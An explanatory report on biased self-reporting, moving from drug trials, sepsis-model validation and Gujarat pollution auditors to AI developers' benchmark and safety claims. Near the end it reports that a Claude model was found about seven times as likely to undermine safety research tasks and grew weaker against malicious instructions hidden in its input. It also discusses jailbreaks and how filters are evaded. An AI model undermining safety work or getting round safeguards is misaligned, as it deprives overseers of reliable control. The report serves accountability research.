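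Oostrom also found some truth in the innocent explanation. Companies do test more effective drugs, and they also choose weaker competitors. Cochrane's ratios therefore mix bias with real differences between products, so they are not a suitable discount to apply directly to company research. The same caution applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, in which 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, against 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors may cite a trial often because the treatment worked.

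The bias does not appear everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry funding. Yet 18 of 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance. A company-funded study can evidently report modest benefits and still describe them favourably.

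### Companies reported more often than universities

Companies are much more likely than universities to report clinical trial results on the EU's public register. The European Commission requires whoever runs a trial on the register to post the results there within 12 months of finishing. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) checked all 7,274 trials whose results were due and found that 49.5% had reported. According to Times Higher Education's *European universities failing to report clinical trial results*, the rate was 68% for commercial sponsors and 11% for universities, hospitals, governments and charities.

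The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Half of EU clinical trials not complying with guidelines, study finds* explains that just under 30% of trials marked as completed in the register had no completion date, so nobody could tell whether their results were overdue. Some finished trials were also listed as "ongoing". These errors make the exact percentages uncertain, but they would have to affect one group much more than the other to account for a gap between 68% and 11%.

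The requirement applied equally to both groups, and neither yet faced the threat of fines. The gap probably exists because companies need regulators to approve their products, so they employ people to meet regulators' deadlines. At a university, reporting may depend on individual researchers who have moved on to other projects. Goldacre and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Some evidence suggests that a legal duty also matters within universities. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* raised the concern that universities' recent efforts to improve reporting may have reached only the small minority of their trials covered by EU rules. Their other trials are far more numerous and can be just as important.

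Public monitoring can put pressure on sponsors when the authorities do little. Goldacre and colleagues built a website that continuously tracks which sponsors are overdue in reporting results, and anyone can use it to look up a company or university. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the American authorities had left more than $5 billion in potential fines for late reporting uncollected.

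All of this is consistent with the evidence of sponsorship bias. A company can post every result on a register that few doctors read, while its journal articles and advertising feature the best ones. But once the results are posted, an outsider can catch the discrepancy without the company's help.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, an American company that makes software for hospital records, sells an AI model that estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals use it. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, hospitals commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

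Researchers usually summarise a model's accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers who tested the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A company that quoted only the 0.83 would be reporting a real result, but the model would have been no better than guessing for a hospital at the bottom of the range. The first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, which may partly explain the variation.

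Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the model now learns from each hospital's own data. The multicentre validation tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These AUCs are a clear improvement, but accuracy still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were not very informative.

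A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms because sepsis is uncommon. For example, if 5% of patients had sepsis and a model flagged 80% of them along with 15% of the other patients, only 22% of its alerts would be correct. Similarly, most passes from Microsoft's gap protocol would be false if topological regions were rare.

The AUC also depends on choices testers make. Doctors have several definitions of sepsis, and a model can do better on one than another. Testers can judge the model by the highest score it gives each patient during a stay or by every score it produces. Two honest teams could therefore report different AUCs for the same model in the same hospital.

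### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditors are a common remedy for self-interested reporting. A large randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that whether this remedy works depends on who the auditors answer to.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and send a report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

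Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for it and left the rest under the old rules. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
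- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- from the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

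The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants that were not paying them, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of the particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give good reasons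 to think those readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by a factor of ten, but in less than 10% of cases where the plant was no more than 50% over.

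The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The pollution reported under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They point out that the experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, plants or auditors might have found ways to influence the back-checkers.

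### What carries over to AI developers

No AI regulator is known to hold files like the FDA's. System cards cover only the tests that developers chose to report, so nobody can repeat the antidepressant comparison for AI, and the size of any reporting bias is unknown.

The drug figures cannot fill this gap. Journals exaggerated the effects of antidepressants by 32%, but it would be a mistake to take that much off a developer's test scores, which measure something different. A developer may also want a high score on some tests, such as coding, and a low score on others, such as how much a model helps with weapons.

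AI developers could have more room to select favorable results because their tests are cheaper to repeat. According to Oostrom, a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, which limits how many a company can run. An AI developer might run dozens of versions of an evaluation. If the scores of different versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of five versions will overstate the true score by 2.3 points on average, and the best of 20 by 3.7. The low cost also makes it easier for outsiders to rerun the tests on any model they can access.

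The evidence on mechanisms applies to AI better than the numbers do. Sponsored drug trials passed most of the usual quality checks and still favoured the sponsor, so even a carefully run AI evaluation can mislead if it is reported selectively. Registration addresses selective reporting more directly than quality checks do. A developer could file its planned tests with a regulator before running them, then report every result. Experience with the European register suggests that someone would also have to check whether the results were reported.

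AI developers generally choose their own outside evaluators, as the plants in the Gujarat experiment did under the old rules. An evaluator that hopes for more work, or for access to the next model, has a reason to be lenient even if the developer doesn't pay it. A regulator could instead assign evaluators, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests.

Parts of this would be harder in AI. Random assignment needs a reasonably large pool of qualified evaluators, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. The back-checkers could also use the same equipment and procedures as the auditors at the same outlet. Two AI evaluators may get different scores because one was better at eliciting the model's abilities, so a mismatch would not necessarily mean that the first had been dishonest. The plants that cut their pollution were mostly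 those facing serious penalties, so accurate reports on AI models may do little to change developers' behavior if developers expect no consequences from a bad report.

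## Independent retests of AI developers' capability claims

Nobody can yet measure how selectively AI developers report their results, but outsiders can often check a single claim about what a model can do. Three well-known checks in 2025 each showed that an announcement had been misleading, though in different ways. Models have since become far more capable, so these cases are now better evidence about how developers report results than about what AI can do.

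### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of 25.2%, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying on a livestream that o3 managed this "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let the model do an unusual amount of computing on each problem.

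OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own results on 18 April. In Epoch's test, o3 scored about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts), more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 instead of Epoch's 290). The choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap if the larger set includes the smaller one. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers, so o3 would score about 16% on the 290 problems even if it failed every additional one.

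The model had also changed. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a different benchmark, said the released version was not the one it had tested in December.

OpenAI had not made up its headline figure, and its December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's. But anyone who expected the coming product to match the headline figure would have overestimated its score by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch could not determine which explanation for the gap mattered most. It had the same difficulty earlier with the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's comment on that gap: "We lack full insight into their methods."

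Readers of the FrontierMath paper also did not know at first that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to make the company's involvement public. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but did not receive it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement.

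The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it broke this agreement. But a company can benefit from the answers without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. Epoch started preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, but the set was not ready to serve as a check when OpenAI announced o3's score.

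Whether o3 had scored 10% or 25% soon mattered little. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a harder group of 50 problems, on which the best score at launch was about 5%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the revised Tier 4.

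Flaws in the test partly explained some of the earlier low scores. Models kept reaching the limit on how much text they could process per problem, so Epoch raised it tenfold in November 2025. Two months later, Epoch found an error in the grading of one Tier 4 problem and a flaw in another problem itself. Several models had answered the first correctly but received no credit. The tier had only 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

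The test set-up still affects scores greatly. EconoTimes (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's puzzle benchmark, Astra scored 62.7% when the foundation used its standard software and 99.9% when it used a different connection to the model. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. Both scores are genuine, but the lower one shows how Astra compares with other models under common conditions, while the higher one shows how well it can do under favourable ones.

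### Llama 4 and the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where people see two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Its organisers use the votes to rate each model, and companies advertise high rankings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the result they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025.

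Arena also did not guarantee that the version of a model on its leaderboard was the one the public could use. In the best-known example, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released.

To see how much ratings vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling Arena that the two copies were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them.

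A company that can choose between such scores will tend to publish one that is too high. Suppose a model's true rating is 1,200, and each test gives either 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. A single test is right on average. If the company tests two identical copies and publishes the better score, it will publish 1,190 only when both copies score low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is therefore

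0.25 × 1,190 + 0.75 × 1,210 = 1,205

With five copies, the average rises to 1,209. Real errors follow a bell curve more closely, so the best score keeps rising as the company tests more copies. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the margins above imply, the best of 27 identical copies will be about 20 points too high on average. Similarly, measuring more devices in Delft made a false plateau more likely.

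Meta's 27 versions were probably not identical, and some may really have been better than others, which would make the inflation smaller than it looks. If the versions' true ratings also varied, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring version would score about 45 points above the average one. About 36 of those points would reflect a better model, and only nine would be luck.

Singh and colleagues' simulations combine these two effects, so their results are not estimates of inflation alone. The results are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Their evidence that private testing happened is much stronger than their evidence about how much it raised anyone's rating.

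Even a real improvement on Arena may not extend to other tasks. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test that closely tracks Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Private testing also gives companies more of this data, because they can collect the questions users ask each version.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits its own models to Arena. They disclosed this, and anyone can check the arithmetic of choosing the best score for themselves. They recommended that Arena publish the score of every version a company submits. This would show readers the failures as well as the successes, as drug trial registration does.

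### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that records which ones are open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

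Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a published solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. Weil's post was taken down, and OpenAI staff who had shared it apologised.

The result was useful, and Bloom praised the model's ability to search the literature. The overclaim came from changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved". It was unusually easy to correct because the relevant papers were public, the person who maintained the list was paying attention, and no one needed OpenAI's records.

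AI systems went on to solve open problems themselves. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists several results from 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten more problems, including several of Erdős's.

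Readers cannot tell from these successes how often AI succeeds, because companies rarely disclose which problems their models tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To measure a success rate, they selected 68 problems still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four scored zero.

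That is not AI's success rate on open problems in general, because Bloom chose these problems partly for their difficulty, and a company can spend far more than $300 on one it cares about. But the systems' scores are comparable, since every system attempted the same problems under the same conditions, and the failures are public.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Many of the 2026 results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. If a proof passes, it doesn't matter whether its author is honest or had a financial interest in the result. It also doesn't matter if 10,000 attempts failed first, whereas choosing the best of 27 noisy scores inflates the result.

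This means that others can check a machine-checked proof without trusting whoever found it, even if finding it took enormous effort. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains what a reader still has to confirm.

Above all, the statement in Lean has to match the claim in words. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone wrote this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. A more dangerous mistake would be to write a statement that is true but weaker than the announced claim, because Lean would accept its proof.

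OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked its main result. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

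Readers also have to be able to run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it until Anthropic provided access to a much larger machine. Lean can also have faults, and its developers have had to fix a bug that could have caused it to accept a false proof. But outsiders can find and fix these problems without seeing a company's private records.

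OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is an example of a difficult claim. Physicists use the theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced the proof in late October 2026, around the same time as a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard some computing problems are. Moon (2026) describes the second result in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

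OpenAI gave the Yang–Mills proof to five outside experts before the public could see it. In early November, they were checking that its definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the experts announced the proof's release on 9 November, after weeks of frustration among mathematicians. Until then, other mathematicians could not see the proof's certificate, so they had to trust OpenAI or the experts.

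The committee reviewing OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory accepted it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer can determine whether such a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Without experts who knew what the theorem needed to state, a valid proof could have been accepted as support for a slightly overstated claim.

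### Credit and importance

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. Lean could not have detected this, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not who had the ideas.

A dispute over another 2026 result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, raised the same issue. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, asked in a statement whether private sessions with OpenAI's coding tool might have shaped the company's proof, according to a summary by Torres (2026) in *No. 025*. This is one side's account, and the question cannot be settled from the proof. The mathematician Olga Holtz argued that verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

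Independent experts can check whether AI systems credit their sources, though this takes more work than running a program. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. A more elaborate system built on Astra solved nine, and seven of its solutions had adequate citations.

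Judging a result's importance also takes experts. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it matters. The Yang–Mills result is clearly important, but existence is only half of the Millennium Prize problem, and a headline could easily suggest that OpenAI had solved all of it.

### Why a missing ability has no certificate

A developer can show that a model has an ability with one success. If a model proves a theorem in Lean, it can prove that theorem, however many times it failed first. To show that a model lacks an ability, the developer would have to rule out success with every prompt, every tool and any amount of computing. If others can modify the model, the developer would also have to rule out success after further training.

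Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon and sees no successes in 300 attempts. The formula that gave Microsoft its 9% limit gives an upper limit of 1.2% here. This limit applies only to attempts like the ones the developer made. A better scaffold could raise the success rate well above it, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Even a very low rate can matter when a model has many users. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a million attempts would produce about 100 successes.

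Estimating a ceiling on what AI models can do takes a lot of work, even in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pools more than 100 test runs by GPT-5 and other models of its time. It concludes that, between them, these models would probably solve fewer than 70% of the problems however many times they tried. The estimate was careful, but it extrapolated from the scaffolds that Epoch had data for, so a much better scaffold could have pushed the models past that limit. Mathematics is also easier to test than weapons capabilities, because the answers are quick to grade and a successful test harms nobody.

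Mathematicians can sometimes prove a negative, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no solution exists among infinitely many possibilities. A model is a mathematical object too, so in principle someone could prove that it never produces a certain output. But nobody has defined useful help with a weapon as exactly as mathematicians define a whole number. It would be possible to state a proof about a list of forbidden phrases, but the model could give the same help in other words. The Yang–Mills committee also had to match a formal statement to a claim, but useful help with a weapon has no accepted definition to match.

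The number of possible prompts also makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 units of text, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 units, far too many to test one by one. A proof would need to use some regularity in how the model works, as proofs about all whole numbers do, and no known method can do this for such a broad claim.

The low scores on dangerous tasks that developers report in system cards are therefore informative only to the extent that the developers tried to get high ones. Developers have a commercial reason to try hard in mathematics, where OpenAI used "aggressive" computing to show what o3 could do, but less reason when a high score would delay a release. A regulator could ask a developer to run its dangerous-capability tests with at least the computing and scaffolding behind its best advertised scores. A low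 score would still not prove that the model lacked an ability, but this rule would prevent the developer from basing safety claims on a weaker set-up than the one it used to advertise the model.

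## Close readings of AI developers' safety reports

A reader who cannot rerun a developer's tests can still check whether the published results support the developer's conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, did this in June 2025 for reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argues that the companies reported that their models did well on dangerous tasks without explaining why these results meant the models were safe.

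### OpenAI's biology tests for o3

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model that could do so would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework, and OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached it. To get from test scores to that conclusion, OpenAI needed an argument roughly like this:

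1. A model is at the High level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.
2. Any model with that ability would get at least a certain score on OpenAI's tests.
3. o3 scored lower than that.
4. Therefore, o3 is not at the High level.

OpenAI supplied the first step and o3's scores, but not the score required for the second step. A human expert's score would be an obvious choice, but with that score the third step is false. o3 did so well on the first of four tests that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", and it matched or clearly beat the experts on the other three.

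OpenAI may have had a good reason for its conclusion. Written questions cannot show whether a model could coach a novice through laboratory work, so a model might outscore experts and still be of little help. But then the evidence that o3 was safe would have to come from something other than these four tests. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended the companies' high thresholds in a similar way, arguing that the tests don't require a model to remember things over a long task or learn as it goes. He accepted that this would make the tests almost worthless as measures of capability, and he could not see why Anthropic had then treated one of its two new models as possibly dangerous and the other as safe.

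The other companies' reports had similar gaps. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but not how people did. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the other three, though on one test the experts had taken a harder version. Anthropic used three simulated computer networks as a key test of whether Claude Opus 4 could carry out serious cyberattacks. An earlier model had already broken into two of them. Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 did "generally" better on all three, so readers could not tell whether it had broken into all three.

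### Signs of weak elicitation

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies had not tried hard enough to draw out what their models could do. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from one Claude model and 0.24 from its successor. METR, which evaluates AI models, had previously got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain the difference. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think Meta's model was dangerous, but Meta's argument for its safety had failed.

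A model's measured ability also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and someone who can check the answers needs only one success. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

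Stein-Perlman says he picked these examples because they were bad, and that the companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that companies sometimes greatly underestimate their models' abilities. Poor elicitation nearly always lowers scores, so reported abilities are probably too low on average. But his examples cannot support his broader conclusion that the shortfall is generally substantial.

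### The STREAM comparison

A checklist is a more systematic way to read the reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It covers, for example, how many questions a test has, who graded the answers, how much scores vary between runs and how well experts did. In October 2025, Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had helped write the standard, applied it as a checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of them scored each test separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

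No report came close to meeting every criterion for any test. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. The companies also left out different details. On the virology test that all three used, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. It is hard to argue that a detail is too dangerous or difficult to publish when a competitor has published it for the same test.

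These reports predate the standard, and three reports on one kind of risk cannot represent the industry today. Companies could also misuse a good score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for a common format for test results, calls it "safetywashing" to present complete documentation as if it showed that the tests were rigorous.

### From missing abilities to safeguards

Developers have since largely stopped claiming that their best models lack dangerous biological abilities. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not established that the model crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons but could not rule it out, so it applied stronger protections (Samadi 2026, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*). By the end of August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

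Rising scores made the older claim hard to defend. In April 2026, SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge, though the model's results on more practical tasks were less conclusive. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High", after the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks.

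A developer that says a model lacks an ability has to show that serious attempts to draw it out failed. A developer that relies on safeguards has to show instead that:

- the safeguards stop people who are trying hard to get around them, in every product that offers the model;
- thieves cannot copy the model, because they could run a stolen copy without the filters;
- the safeguards keep working after release, as attackers learn from one another.

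A high success rate in testing may not be enough. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer can ban a user after a few suspicious ones. Protection therefore depends on both the filter and how well the developer monitors its users.

Safeguards look strong when unskilled attackers test them, just as a model looks incapable when its abilities are poorly elicited. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) considers the claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. An outsider would need the jailbreaks, the grading rules and the model version to judge that claim, but the developer typically keeps the jailbreaks private and leaves out the grading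 rules.

There is also no agreed way to decide whether safeguards are good enough, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI. It recommends shared tests and separate results for each way a developer offers the model. It also recommends that developers report how often their safeguards block harmless questions, since a filter that blocked every question about biology would otherwise seem to work perfectly.

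Safeguards work in layers, which testers can check separately. The model itself may refuse a request, or a filter may block it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of the model rarely refused requests when OpenAI had switched off the filters, although versions with all the safeguards refused every request. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. If SecureBio had tested only the complete system, it would not have noticed that the early version relied almost entirely on the filters.

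Developers still claim that their models lack certain abilities, because they have to argue that a model is below the next threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High but not Critical for biology, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for the two levels. OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion about o3, and the same question now applies to the Critical level.

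### Scores for safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework should explain in advance how the developer will make such decisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for firm promises than for phrases like "may consider", and then took a weighted average.

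Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies could therefore have done much better using existing provisions, but parts of the standard went beyond anything a company had written down.

No company scored above 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the weakest area. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI mostly described research still to be done.

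These scores grade what companies write, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues accept this limitation, and say that without independent audits outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a thin document is careful or one with a detailed document is careless. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also earn points for having a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything.

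The objection is a good reason not to treat the scores as a ranking of how safe the companies are, but it doesn't make the frameworks more useful as assurances. A company that promises only that it "may consider" pausing development can keep that promise without ever pausing, so outsiders can learn very little from the promise about what the company will do.

Rankings also change with what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while Stein-Perlman's website, which also considers research and other practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses companies more broadly, also put Anthropic first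 and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The framework study had not scored DeepSeek or Mistral because neither had published a framework, so its median, already low, covers only companies that had published one.

### Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic published a joint system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's own testing software, private scoring methods or very large amounts of computing power, and others on settings that the public could not use.

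Even ordinary testing was difficult. Fable 5's safeguards could redirect a question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its main index. Mythos 5 was not available to the public. For a time, Anthropic shut down both models to comply with an American export order.

Outsiders could still compare Anthropic's summary with the details. Anthropic's announcement described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". But in tests included in the system card, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older models to undermine safety research tasks. The card also showed that Mythos 5 had become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations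 about self-harm.

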